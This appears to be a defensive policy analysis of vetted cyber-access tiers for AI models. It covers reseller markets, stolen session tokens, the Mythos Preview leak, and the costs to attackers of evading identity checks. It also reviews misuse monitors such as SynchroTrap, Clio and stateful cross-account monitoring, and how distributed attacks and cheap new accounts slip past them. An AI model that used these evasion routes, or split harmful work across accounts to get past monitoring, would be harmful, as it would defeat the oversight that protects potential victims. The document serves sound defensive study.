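- **Text-message services** provide foreign phone numbers for sign-up checks.
- **Card merchants and proxy networks** let someone in China pay as if they were an overseas customer.
- **Programmers** study Anthropic's software to find login shortcuts and to notice when its detection methods change.

Hardly anyone runs the whole chain, so a ban removes only one part, which somebody else can replace. If Anthropic closes an account, the reseller replaces it with another from its stock. If a reseller shuts down, its customers can move to a competitor, and Qian writes that suppliers can set up a new proxy within hours.

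According to Anthropic's data, some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, which suggests that rival companies were buying from the same resellers. In another case, Anthropic traced a funding application for research on smallpox-like viruses to a reseller's account that more than a dozen unrelated customers were using. The account's operator connected through proxies that a banned account farm had also used.

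In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave virologists in unsupported countries covert access to Claude. The operator returned within days, and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions under new identities. The platform had sent its users' requests through a service with zero data retention, which hid what they were asking, and they could still reach Claude that way after the ban. An outsider who got in through one of the zero-retention organisations in Anthropic's cyber programme would have their requests hidden in the same way, though the banned accounts were not vetted cyber accounts.

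In April 2026 Anthropic began asking selected users for photo ID and a live selfie. According to Qian, suppliers can get around this by using AI to fake the documents and faces, or by sending agents to poorer countries in Africa or Latin America to recruit people who will complete the check. Qian bases the account of recruitment on informal conversations and desk research, and gives no prices or numbers for it. The account is plausible, since people have sold iris registrations in much the same way, but it is weaker evidence than Anthropic's records of replaced accounts. It also concerns checks on ordinary users, not applications for a vetted tier.

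### Why access can cost a tenth of the official price

Resellers usually charge one yuan, about 14 US cents, for usage that would cost a dollar at Anthropic's official rate. Qian explains that they can get access cheaply by farming free credit for new accounts, misusing student and corporate discounts, or buying other people's unused allowances. They can also divide one $200 monthly subscription among several customers. If those customers together used $2,000 worth of access at pay-as-you-go rates, the reseller would break even at a tenth of the official price. Some resellers may use accounts that thieves opened with stolen cards, which cost them almost nothing, but nobody knows how common this is.

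Okta, which sells sign-in and identity products, looked at several resellers in *Free tokens for sale* (August 2026). One of them, Poison Claude, openly explains that it buys accounts with bonus credits, such as the $100 that Amazon gives new cloud customers, and sells access to them for 5% to 15% of the official price. A configuration error exposed the site's own count of 881 users.

This business has thin margins. Selling $100 of credit at 10% of its face value brings in $10, so each account must cost less than that. A sign-up check that added $15 to the cost of each account would eliminate the profit even at Poison Claude's highest rate, whereas a 26-cent phone number barely reduces it.

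Startup credits are worth far more effort to obtain. Anthropic offers startups up to $100,000 in credit, and Google offers some AI startups up to $350,000. Resold at a tenth of face value, $100,000 of credit would bring in $10,000, enough to justify buying an old company and doing a lot of paperwork. That may be why startup programmes were among the routes people exploited most. Another reseller, Ecomagent, advertises that its low prices come from startup credit, though Okta could not confirm which cloud service the responses to its tests came from.

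Like startup programmes, vetted tiers offer a valuable status, which gives impostors a reason to prepare a careful application. A reseller could also spread the cost of a vetted account over many customers. If the account cost $5,000 to obtain and 50 people used it, each would need to pay only $100.

Resellers may also make money by saving their customers' prompts and answers and selling them for training other models. Qian reports that several Chinese developers described this as the real source of profit, but Qian could not verify that resellers do it systematically. Anthropic's September data add some support, showing that SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, had bought transcripts of conversations with Claude from data vendors, and that MiniMax ran its own reseller through a shell company, apparently to collect such transcripts.

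This should worry criminals as well as honest customers. Someone who asks for an exploit through a reseller gives that reseller a record of the request, which it could sell or use for blackmail.

### Whether buyers get what they pay for

A reseller can also save money by sending requests to a cheaper model than the one it advertises. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues at CISPA, a security research centre in Germany, tested for this in *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026). They searched code published with academic papers for the web addresses of unofficial AI services, and found 17 services that 187 papers had used. They then audited three popular ones in depth, testing eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on each. ChinaTalk's article gives the impression that they audited all 17.

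To identify a model, the researchers sent it a fixed set of questions and compared its answers with those of known models. In 11 of the 24 tests, the answers matched a different model from the one advertised. Two services that advertised GPT-5, for example, gave answers that most resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a small, freely downloadable Chinese model. When the researchers tried the method on services they had set up themselves, it wrongly flagged honest ones 3% of the time. At that rate, 24 honest services would produce about one false alarm.

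Four of the 11 mismatches pointed to a newer or larger model than the one advertised, so not every mismatch came from substituting a cheaper model. Some services passed the test but still gave poor answers. All three appeared to serve the real Gemini 2.5 Flash, but through them it scored about 37% on a medical exam, compared with 83.82% through Google's official service. Zhang and colleagues suspect the resellers had reduced the model's reasoning to save money.

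This is better evidence than a provider's own data, because outsiders can repeat the tests. But it covers only three services in late 2025 and no Claude models, and the market changes quickly. Four of the 17 services had closed by the time the researchers finished writing.

The audit also gives a reason to be careful with advertisements. A Telegram offer of access to GPT-6 Cyber doesn't show that anybody has breached Daybreak Red, because the seller might deliver a weaker model or nothing at all. Okta contacted one seller who offered an account with an AI video service for $40, and found that he had a history of cheating customers and that a criminal forum had banned him. Dishonest sellers help providers to some extent by making stolen access less reliable for attackers.

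### Stolen sessions and keys

A thief can also take over an account that somebody else opened honestly. When a user signs in to a website, the site puts a session token in their browser so that they don't have to sign in again on every page. Malware called an infostealer can copy that token. The thief can then load it into another browser and use the account without entering a password or a second factor.

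In *Signing in without actually signing in* (September 2026), Okta examined a batch of stolen data released free on Telegram the month before. The data came from 5,871 infected computers in 162 countries. Okta found 561 Anthropic session tokens on 404 of the computers, and 164 of the tokens had not expired. It also found 2,937 encrypted login tokens, most of them from OpenAI, and 24 working API keys for four AI services, including OpenAI.

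Okta's summary that most of the infected computers held AI-related tokens is misleading because it counts general Google and Microsoft logins. The 404 computers with Anthropic tokens were about 7% of the total. Okta also counted unexpired tokens but did not report testing them, so some may no longer have worked. However, the data came from a single free sample, and criminals sell much larger collections by subscription.

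Thieves use stolen AI access for attacks. Anthropic describes a criminal who stole an API key during one intrusion and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Kirk (2026) adds in *Inside the underground market for AI access* that such theft makes attacks harder to trace because the account belongs to an innocent customer.

None of the tokens or keys in Okta's study is known to have come from a vetted account. A thief who stole a session from a Daybreak user would probably get that user's looser safeguards too, unless OpenAI asked for further proof. Such a session might be hard to find. If one Claude account in 1,000 had vetted access, a batch of 164 working sessions would have about a 15% chance of including one from a vetted account. Thieves already have software that picks out sessions for AI services, but they might have to try each account to learn its tier.

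Both companies' strong sign-in requirements for vetted users help against stolen passwords and fake login pages. They do not stop someone from using a stolen session or API key, as Okta points out. Other requirements do more:

- **Replacing API keys every seven days**, which Anthropic requires of organisations with Defense Access, would have cut the criminal's three weeks to one at most. Its ban on long-lived keys from December 15 should help further.
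- **Using devices the organisation controls**, which Anthropic requires for Red Team Access, makes infection less likely. One victim in Okta's sample had downloaded an infected copy of a computer game, which a well-managed work computer would normally block.

Individuals are less well protected, because someone with Defense Access or Daybreak Blue may use the same computer for security work and games. A provider could tie each session to one device, so a copied token would not work elsewhere. Browsers have begun to support this, but websites have to adopt it too. The provider could also require users to tap their security key before the model answers a request that only their tier allows. That would stop a thief with a copied token, but it would inconvenience a defender whose AI agent runs unattended overnight.

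Okta sells continuous session monitoring and recommends it. Its advice to restrict accounts to known network addresses and set spending limits on keys is useful even to companies that don't buy from Okta.

### The Mythos Preview incident

The clearest reported failure of restricted access happened in April 2026, when Anthropic was offering Claude Mythos Preview to only about 40 organisations. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that a handful of people in a private Discord chat had been using the model since the day Anthropic announced it.

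One member worked for a contractor that evaluated Anthropic's models. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the group used that member's credentials and located the model using details from a data breach at Mercor, an AI training company. A person familiar with the group showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. The group reportedly did not use the model for cyberattacks, but that claim came from the same person.

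Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment. It had no indication that the activity had spread beyond the vendor or affected its own systems.

The group used genuine access that the contractor's worker had been given for a different purpose, so nobody had to fool an identity check or invent a company. Vetting the 40 organisations more strictly would not have helped, because the weak point was a supplier outside that list. A provider therefore has to control its contractors' access as carefully as its customers'.

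The risk of a leak also grows with the number of people behind each approval. David Lindner, a security executive at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people probably had access across the approved companies, and that a leak was bound to happen. If 4,000 people had access and one in 1,000 was willing to share it, there would be four leaks, even if every organisation on the list was honest. Lindner also thought that China must already have the model, but his only evidence was the ease of this breach.

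### Why silence about vetted tiers is weak evidence

In September, Anthropic reported that it had found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models among the cases it investigated, and had seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview. This is only partly reassuring, because the findings concern particular models rather than everyone with vetted access. They also cover activity that Anthropic disrupted up to August 2026, before it introduced its current three tiers in October.

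The same investigations covered a criminal who had broken into several companies and extorted them. He claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of his victims. If that is true, he could have shown a provider real evidence of legitimate security research while running an extortion business.

There is little public evidence about how often people misuse vetted tiers, and a lack of reported cases would not show that misuse is rare. Exploit requests are dual-use, so the provider may never notice misuse. If it does, it decides whether to disclose the case, and disclosure could embarrass both the provider and the organisation it approved. Anthropic says it selects its published cases because they are notable or new, so they cannot show how common any kind of misuse is. The Discord group became known because somebody talked to a reporter, and a more careful group would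 have avoided that.

Providers could produce better evidence by reviewing a random sample of vetted accounts and publishing the result. If reviewers examined 300 accounts and found no misuse, they could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about 1%, provided they could recognise misuse. Among 2,000 approved organisations, a rate just under 1% would still mean almost 20 abusers.

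## Linking accounts and withdrawing trust

Even if a provider knew that about 20 of its 2,000 approved organisations were misusing their access, it would still have to find out which ones. It can look for linked accounts, monitor each user's behaviour over time, and withdraw trust in stages. Social networks have done this for longer than AI companies and have published more detailed results, so the best measurements are of ordinary social media accounts.

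### Clues that link accounts

People who run many accounts usually reuse something, such as a payment card, a device, a network address, a daily schedule or the wording of a prompt. Anthropic linked the accounts in DeepSeek's distillation campaign through shared payment methods, identical usage patterns and coordinated timing. It then used request metadata to trace some of them to individual researchers. Repetition can also make a harmless-looking prompt suspicious. Anyone might ask Claude to act as an expert data analyst, but few honest customers send variations of that request tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts.

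Two accounts that pay with the same card probably have the same owner. A shared network address is much weaker evidence, because the users may just be at the same university. *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) reports that a few addresses each served more than 100,000 Facebook users a day.

### SynchroTrap

Cao and colleagues built SynchroTrap, which Facebook used to find large groups of accounts acting together. It exploits the attackers' economics. They have a limited number of machines, and a customer who pays for 10,000 likes wants them by a deadline, so their accounts tend to do the same things at about the same time. SynchroTrap works in five steps:

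1. It records each action as a user, a time and a shared object, such as the network address the user came from or the page they liked.
2. It counts two users' actions as a match if they involve the same object and happen close together, for example within an hour.
3. It calculates how similar two users are over a period such as a week, by dividing their matched actions by all their distinct actions. If one account uploads ten photos from an address, another uploads eight, and six match, their similarity is 6 / (10 + 8 − 6), or 0.5.
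4. It links every pair above a chosen similarity. Accounts that are linked directly or through others form a group.
5. It discards groups of fewer than 200 accounts, because Facebook's security team found that almost everyone in the larger groups was malicious.

In August 2013 SynchroTrap found 1,156 groups containing more than two million accounts. Facebook's other defences had missed about 1.9 million of these. Security staff inspected random samples from each of the five activities SynchroTrap monitored, and confirmed at least 99% of the sampled accounts as malicious. The error rates in those samples imply that SynchroTrap wrongly flagged roughly 9,000 users in a month.

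Some of the malicious accounts had enough real friends to rank well under SybilRank, so SynchroTrap can catch accounts that trust graphs miss. Attackers can respond by spreading out their activity, which makes each account less productive. Cao and colleagues prove an upper limit on how many accounts could act on one object without SynchroTrap grouping them, but the limit is too high to be useful, at about 2 × 10⁴⁹ accounts for a week divided into hours.

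An AI provider could use the same method against farms of ordinary accounts, with payment cards or prompt templates as the shared objects. It would work badly inside a vetted tier, because attackers who filled all 75 Red Team seats at an approved firm would still be well below the threshold of 200. Lowering the threshold would risk flagging honest colleagues, who also work at the same hours, from the same office, on the same client's systems.

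### Deep Entity Classification

Facebook later built a system to detect abusive accounts that its other defences had missed. Xu, Goossen and colleagues (2021) explain in *Deep Entity Classification* that the system classifies an account by looking at the accounts connected to it. An attacker can easily control how many friend requests his own account sends, but not how many its friends send.

For each account, the system computes more than 20,000 averages, percentages and similar statistics about connected people, groups, devices and network addresses, usually up to two steps away. It leaves out the account's own features because an experimental spam detector had learned to treat posting a link as the main sign of spam and flagged almost everybody who posted one.

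Training on so many numbers takes many examples, and human judgements are expensive, so Xu and colleagues trained the system in two stages. They first taught a neural network to condense the 20,000 numbers into 32, using more than 30 million accounts marked as abusive because of user reports, simple rules or known attacks, and a larger set of presumably innocent ones. Many of these labels were wrong, but they were good enough for this stage. They then trained a second model on the 32 numbers, using 240,000 accounts that people had reviewed.

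Among accounts that had already passed Facebook's early checks, the two-stage system caught 50% of the abusive ones when set so that 95% of its flags were correct. Without the second stage, it caught 22%. A model that used only each account's own behaviour could not reach 95% correct flags at any setting. Over a month of real use, at least 97% of the full system's flags were correct, and Xu and colleagues estimate that it reduced the abusive share of active accounts from 5.2% to 3.8%. Attackers had adapted to some earlier systems within hours, but Facebook had no reports of them adapting to this one.

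AI users have no friend lists, but a provider can still link accounts that share a card, a device or an employer. Suppose a provider has banned 40% of the accounts that paid with prepaid cards from one batch. A new account that uses a card from that batch deserves a closer look before it has done anything wrong, but not a ban, because an honest student may have bought the card in the same shop.

### What AI providers do now

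Anthropic has a tool called Clio for studying how people use Claude. According to *Clio* (2024), a model summarises conversations, and software groups the summaries by meaning. Clio normally shows overall patterns without identifying anyone. A safety version can link results to individual accounts, and only a small number of authorised staff can see those results.

Clio's safety version found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but the accounts were working together. It also found accounts that used an identical, complex prompt to get sexually explicit role-play, and others that were reselling access to Claude. Simple text matching would have missed several of these cases because the wording varied. Anthropic's staff investigate suspicious groups by hand, and the company doesn't use Clio's groupings to ban anyone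 automatically.

Clio needs a pattern across many conversations, so it can miss a single case of extreme misuse, which is a serious gap for a vetted tier.

*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes a method Anthropic also has for following one user over time. A user who asks Claude to click a button may be testing a website or defrauding advertisers with thousands of false clicks. One request doesn't show which, but several hundred together usually do. A model therefore summarises each exchange, then writes a report on all the summaries, citing the exchanges that support it. It also rates how harmful the activity looks, so staff know which reports to read. Staff check the cited exchanges and a random sample of others before warning or banning anyone.

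Anthropic's staff compared summaries with the original exchanges and found 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to judge whether the use was harmful. Sumers and colleagues don't report how many abusers the method misses. In early 2025 Anthropic was extending the method to advanced cyber risks.

Similarly, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company improved its safeguards' ability to use evidence from more than one conversation. It also warns that the safeguards may slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long-running tasks with no obvious connection to security.

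### Why most flags can be wrong

A smaller share of a detector's flags can be correct in practice than in a test if abusive accounts are rarer in practice. Half of the accounts in Facebook's offline test were abusive. With that share, catching 50% of abusers with 95% of flags correct means wrongly flagging about 2.6% of innocent users. If only 5% of accounts were abusive, a detector with the same error rates would be right in only about half of its flags. Facebook evidently used a stricter setting in practice.

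Abuse of AI accounts is probably rarer. Suppose a provider has a million accounts, of which 0.1% are abusive, and a monitor that flags 95% of abusive accounts and 1% of honest ones. It would flag 950 of the 1,000 abusive accounts and 9,990 of the 999,000 honest ones, so fewer than 9% of its flags would be correct.

The table compares this with a vetted tier of 5,000 users under three sets of assumptions. The monitor detects 95% of abusers in every row.

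| Users checked | Abusers | Honest users flagged | Correct flags | False flags | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 ordinary | 1,000 | 1% | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| 5,000 vetted | 5 | 1% | about 5 | about 50 | 8.7% |
| 5,000 vetted, more abuse | 50 | 1% | about 48 | about 50 | 49% |
| 5,000 vetted, more false alarms | 5 | 20% | about 5 | 999 | 0.5% |

A smaller tier makes the flags much easier to review, though each flag is no more reliable. At 15 minutes each, the 10,940 flags in the first row would take about 2,700 hours. The 55 flags in the second row would take only 110 hours, even at two hours each. Two hours is long enough to read the user's recent requests, ask for written permission for the test, and phone the client.

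The case in the last row is a real danger. Monitors built for ordinary accounts look for signs of hacking, and most people in an offensive security tier are hacking something with permission. *Clio* reports that Anthropic's safety classifier wrongly flagged several groups of programming questions related to security. At two hours per flag, the 1,004 flags in the last row would take one person more than a year to review. A monitor for a vetted tier should therefore flag activity outside the work a user was approved to do, such as a penetration tester attacking a company that isn't a client.

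False alarms also accumulate with repeated checks. If a provider checks everyone monthly and its mistakes are independent, a 1% false-alarm rate means that it will wrongly flag about 11% of honest users at least once over a year. In practice, it would probably flag the same people repeatedly because their legitimate work looks suspicious.

A second check can greatly increase the share of flags that are correct. Suppose another monitor examines only the accounts that the first one flagged, and it detects 90% of the abusers among them and wrongly flags 5% of the honest users. If the two monitors make unrelated mistakes, 855 correct flags and about 500 false ones remain, so 63% are correct. However, the provider now misses 145 abusers instead of 50.

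### Following activity across accounts

All of this is harder when many people share an account. A summary of a proxy reseller's account combines many customers' activity, so it can easily miss one customer's attack. In a vetted tier, though, unauthorised resale already breaks the rules, so signs that many people are using one account are enough to justify an investigation, even if the provider hasn't worked out which customer is the attacker.

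An attacker can also divide a harmful project among several accounts so that no single account looks suspicious. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) found that monitors with a history of each user's requests detected hidden misuse better than monitors that check one prompt at a time. But monitors that use this history depend on the user keeping the same account.

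*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a later defence that compares activity across accounts. An ordinary monitor first scores how suspicious each request is, and the system then groups the request with similar activity from other accounts. If a group accumulates enough suspicious material, a language model reads the most suspicious parts together and decides whether they belong to one attack. About 99% of requests don't trigger this step, so most users notice no delay.

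The researchers hid simulated attacks among harmless conversations. With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, their system caught 65.8% of attacks while wrongly refusing something in 1.47% of harmless conversations. An ordinary monitor with the same false-alarm rate caught 55%. When both were made sensitive enough to catch 85% of attacks, the ordinary monitor disrupted 9.01% of harmless conversations and the new system disrupted 4.30%. The new system also caught attackers who reused variations of a jailbreak under different accounts.

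This is a useful improvement, but the test was easier than a vetted tier would be. Harmful conversations made up about 1% of the traffic, which is probably far more than a provider sees. A 1.47% false-alarm rate would disrupt 400 of every 27,200 harmless conversations. The harmless conversations came from coding and web tasks rather than penetration testing, so they were easier to tell apart from attacks. Brown and colleagues found that the system's advantage narrowed as harmless traffic increased, and they say the system doesn't solve the problem.

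*TwinGate* (2026) proposes doing without identities by judging each request against everything the service has recently received, whoever sent it. However, *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao et al., 2026) concludes that monitoring over time can't combine strong protection with few wrongly blocked requests unless the provider also has something like a reliable way to link identities or a barrier to creating new ones. Vetted tiers provide both, so this kind of monitoring should work better there than on ordinary accounts.

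### Customers who leave no record

A provider can check a request as it arrives without storing it, but it can't compare this week's requests with last month's if it has deleted the older ones. Anthropic excludes some customers from Clio for this reason, including trusted organisations with zero-retention agreements.

The rules of Anthropic's cyber programme reflect the same problem. *Cyber Use Case*, an earlier application form, excluded zero-retention organisations. Anthropic later let API customers with zero retention create a separate workspace with retention switched on. This was a sensible compromise because a bank, for example, could keep its ordinary work private while its security team accepted monitoring. The current exemption for some Fable and Mythos customers gives up much of this protection.

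Customers have good reasons to want their data deleted. A penetration test may reveal exactly how to break into a hospital, and a thief who stole the provider's records would get those details. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) adds that monitoring individual queries affects users' privacy much more directly than monitoring how a company trains a model.

A provider could ask exempt organisations to keep their own records for, say, 90 days and produce them after an incident. In case an organisation alters its records first, the provider could keep a cryptographic fingerprint of each exchange, which would not match an altered record. The organisation could still refuse to hand over the records, but the provider could then remove it from the tier. This arrangement would help the provider investigate an attack afterwards but not detect one in progress.

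### Matching the response to the evidence

If a provider automatically banned everyone flagged in the first row of the table, it would ban more than ten honest users for each abuser. It makes more sense to start with a response that costs an honest user little and become stricter as the evidence gets stronger. For a vetted user, the stages might be:

1. **Check who is there.** The provider ends all the user's sessions and asks them to sign in again with their security key. An honest user loses a minute, while a thief with a stolen session loses access.
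2. **Ask about the work.** A tester should be able to name the client and show permission for the test.
3. **Tighten refusals.** The user keeps working with stricter safeguards while a person reviews the case.
4. **Remove the tier.** The user keeps an ordinary account.
5. **Ban the person or the organisation.**

The first step matters because the account's owner may be a victim, and a ban would punish them for the attack. Facebook's security team reviewed some of the accounts that SynchroTrap had detected installing malicious apps, and found that attackers had taken over about 64% of them by using malware or tricking their owners.

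Passing a check should not end the investigation, though. Facebook asked suspicious users to solve a puzzle or enter a code sent by text message. Between 5% and 15% of the accounts that SynchroTrap detected were detected again later, because either the attackers or the real owners had passed these checks.

Some cases are too dangerous to leave in the review queue. If someone seems to be building an exploit for an unpatched flaw in widely used software, the provider can pause their access immediately and have a person review the case within hours. Such evidence justifies a short pause even if most of these pauses turn out to be mistakes, but it doesn't justify a permanent ban.

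### How far each response reaches

Facebook removed 1.3 billion abusive accounts in the last quarter of 2020, most within minutes of registration, according to Xu and colleagues. It still estimated that about 5% of its monthly active users were abusive. When new accounts cost almost nothing, a provider can ban people on an enormous scale without running out of people to ban. Verification makes most responses reach further:

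| Response | If a new identity is cheap | If the provider has verified the identity |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | The user can start again with a clean record | The user knows that the provider can name them |
| Stricter refusals | They last until the user opens another account | They can follow the person to a new account |
| Removing the tier | There is usually no tier to remove | The user needs another identity that passes the checks |
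| Banning the person | It costs them a phone number and some time | They need somebody else's documents |
| Banning the organisation | Its members can sign up separately | They need another firm with its own evidence |
| Sharing indicators | Cards and network addresses soon go out of date | Other companies could recognise the person |

The right-hand column assumes that the provider links all of a user's accounts, which takes some work. According to Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an email that a customer posted online, a team with several organisation accounts had to apply separately for each. Anthropic would therefore need to make sure that a firm it removed under one account didn't keep access under another. This is easier for people who use Claude through another company's app, because Anthropic requires them to link their profile in that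 app to an Anthropic account before they apply.

Banning a whole organisation is the broadest response, but it can punish 74 honest testers for one colleague's abuse. Such a ban is justified if the firm is a front or its managers knew about the abuse. If the managers report the colleague and help with the investigation, removing that one person should usually be enough.

### Sharing warnings between companies

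Someone banned by one provider can apply to another as a new user unless the companies share information. Anthropic says it shares technical indicators of distillation with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. Other companies have also helped Anthropic identify some of the organisations behind distillation campaigns, because they had seen the same activity on their own services.

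Sharing the names of banned users would be more effective but also more dangerous. Suppose three providers each wrongly ban one honest tester in 1,000, and each automatically copies the others' bans. If their mistakes are independent, an honest tester's risk of being wrongly banned from any given service rises from one in 1,000 to about three in 1,000. A wrongly banned tester also loses access to all three services and may have to get the mistake corrected at each one.

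A provider that receives a warning should therefore review the person rather than ban them automatically. The warning should include the reason for the original ban and how confident the first provider was. If the first provider reverses its decision, it should have to tell the others. Some of these records would contain personal data, so providers would have to limit who could see them and how long they kept them.

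### What wrongly flagged users can do

Applying to a vetted programme can work as an appeal for someone with an ordinary account. Anthropic invited people to apply through its *Cyber Use Case* form if they believed its safeguards were blocking legitimate work. This helps a professional with the right documents, but it is less useful to a hobbyist who doesn't want to hand over a passport or to someone whose work is unrelated to security.

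A vetted user has already shown those documents, so sending them again proves little. Somebody needs to look at what the user did and why. When a Facebook user appeals a decision by Deep Entity Classification, a human reviewer investigates the account and can overturn the decision. An AI provider can do the same for a tier of 5,000 users, since Facebook does it for a service with billions.

For an appeal to be useful, the provider would need to tell the user roughly why they lost access, such as "requests against a system outside your approved work". It wouldn't have to reveal how it detected the requests, since that would help attackers avoid detection. Someone who didn't make the original decision should hear the appeal, and quickly, because a defender who loses access during a break-in can't wait two weeks. In the meantime, the provider could restore some access, for example by letting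 a tester analyse malware but not write exploits.

Facebook uses the results of appeals to train later versions of its detector. An AI provider could do the same and learn which kinds of legitimate security work its monitors keep mistaking for attacks.

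## What each tier costs an attacker to reach

Checks, monitoring and bans all burden honest users, so a provider needs to know how much they add to an attacker's costs. A short formula combines the price of getting in, the waiting time and the risk of detection.

### The cost of one successful misuse

Let F be what an attacker spends to get one account admitted, c the monthly cost of maintaining it, and T the number of months before it becomes useful. Let s be the chance that an admitted account finishes the misuse before the provider stops it. Each attempt costs F + cT. If attempts are independent, an attacker needs 1/s of them on average, so the expected cost per successful misuse is

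(F + cT) / s

Rejected applications count towards F. If an application costs $100 and the provider rejects half of them, getting one account admitted costs $200.

The figures in this table are invented to show how the parts interact.

| Route | F | c | T | s | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone-verified ordinary account | $1 | – | 0 | 0.01 | $100 |
| Rented identity in an entry tier | $100 | – | 0 | 0.2 | $500 |
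| Company front in an upper tier | $20,000 | $500 | 12 | 0.3 | about $86,700 |

The rented identity costs 100 times as much as the phone-verified account, but a successful misuse costs only five times as much because the vetted tier loosens the safeguards. Here, that raises the attacker's chance of success, s, from 0.01 to 0.2. Blue had a similarly large effect on requests for proof-of-concept exploits in OpenAI's tests. A tier makes misuse more expensive only if it raises the cost of entry by a larger factor than it raises the attacker's chance of success.

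The cost of misuse through rented identities depends on both the rental price and the success rate. If a passport rents for $30, the price of an iris registration in 2023, a successful misuse costs $150. If the student wants $2,000, it costs $10,000. At the original $100 rent, someone who needs a single exploit might succeed 80% of the time and pay $125 per success, while a gang that needs the model throughout a two-week intrusion might succeed 5% of the time and pay $2,000.

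A front company can earn back some of its costs through honest testing work, so a competent business may be the most dangerous kind of front. If that work makes a profit of $1,000 a month instead of a loss of $500, each attempt costs $8,000 and a successful misuse about $26,700.

The average cost also doesn't show how much an attacker can lose without succeeding. At s = 0.3, about a third of attackers using the company route would fail three times in a row and lose $78,000 and three years. An attacker who tries 100 phone-verified accounts would fail with all of them 37% of the time, but would lose only $100. The company route therefore probably deters cautious attackers more than its average cost suggests.

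### When one ban exposes other accounts

The formula assumes that losing one account has no effect on the next. But a provider that bans an account can look for others with the same card, device or prompts, and ban those too.

Suppose an attacker spends $1,000 on n accounts and uses them one at a time, moving on after each success. Each account succeeds with probability s and is otherwise banned. Each ban has a probability q of exposing all the remaining accounts, so they survive each use with probability u = 1 − (1 − s)q. On average, the attacker gets to use (1 − uⁿ)/(1 − u) accounts, and a share s of those succeed.

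| Chance that a ban exposes the rest | Cost per success with 1,000 phone-verified accounts | Cost per success with 10 rented identities |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 | $500 |
| 1% | about $990 | about $520 |
| 50% | about $49,500 | about $2,010 |
| 100% | about $99,000 | about $4,000 |

Even a 1% chance of exposure makes the phone-verified accounts a tenth as useful, because an attacker who relies on them expects about 99 bans for every success. Linking accounts is less effective against rented identities because the attacker needs fewer of them.

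Attackers can respond by buying accounts only as they need them, so that a ban exposes no unused accounts. A 30-day waiting period prevents this, because an attacker who uses one account a day has to keep 30 in reserve. If one ban exposes all 30, the attacker has to wait another month for replacements. Waiting periods and account linking are therefore much more effective together than separately.

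Attackers can also separate their accounts by using a different card, device and network address for each one. If this added $30 per account, a phone-verified account would cost $31 and a successful misuse would cost $3,100.

Attempts can also depend on one another because the attacker keeps using the same method. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) point out in *Personhood credentials* that attackers who don't change their tactics may be caught again by the same detection methods. Suppose a monitor always catches four of five attackers and never catches the fifth. The average success rate for rented identities is still 0.2, but four attackers will fail however many passports they rent, while the fifth pays $100 for every success. A provider that looks only at the average could miss the attacker it most needs to worry about. Attackers can also learn from failures, since each ban gives them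 a clue about what to change.

### What the access is worth

An attacker will pay for access that brings in more than it costs. A recent test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gives some idea of what the strongest models could do for an attacker who got past every safeguard. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards and let them attack the network without human help.

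*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 runs. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, at a median cost of $429. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, failed every time.

If the model's work costs $168, access is the main expense, since the company front in the example costs about 500 times as much. But the test does not show what an attacker with a vetted account could achieve, because Daybreak Red reduces refusals without removing every safeguard. The test network also had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

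*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security company Irregular, found clearer limits. On its test of attacks on real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 39% of the hard ones and none at the highest level. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 14% of the easy challenges and 17% of the hard ones.

A tier's value to an attacker is how much more they expect to earn with it than with their next best option. Suppose a gang expects $100,000 from each successful intrusion, and succeeds 40% of the time with a freely available model and 60% with a vetted account. Vetted access is worth $20,000 per attempt. The gang would pay $500 for a rented identity, but would pay $86,700 for a company front only if it expected to attack at least five companies before the provider noticed.

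### How long a gate protects a capability

An attacker's next best option is often an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Its developer cannot monitor users, ban them or take the model back. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that people with the weights can often easily remove a model's trained refusals. Restricting access to a closed model therefore keeps a capability from attackers only until an open model has it.

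Three organisations have estimated how long that takes:

- **Epoch AI**, a research group, found in October 2026 that the best open-weight model on its index of cyber ability was 6 to 7 months behind. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, identifies that model as GLM-5.3, made by the Chinese company Zhipu, which is known abroad as Z.ai.
- **AISI** put the gap at 4 to 7 months in July, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.
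- **Anthropic** restricted Mythos Preview in April because of its ability to build exploits. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, describe GLM-5.3, which came out in August, as similarly capable. That would make the gap about four months.

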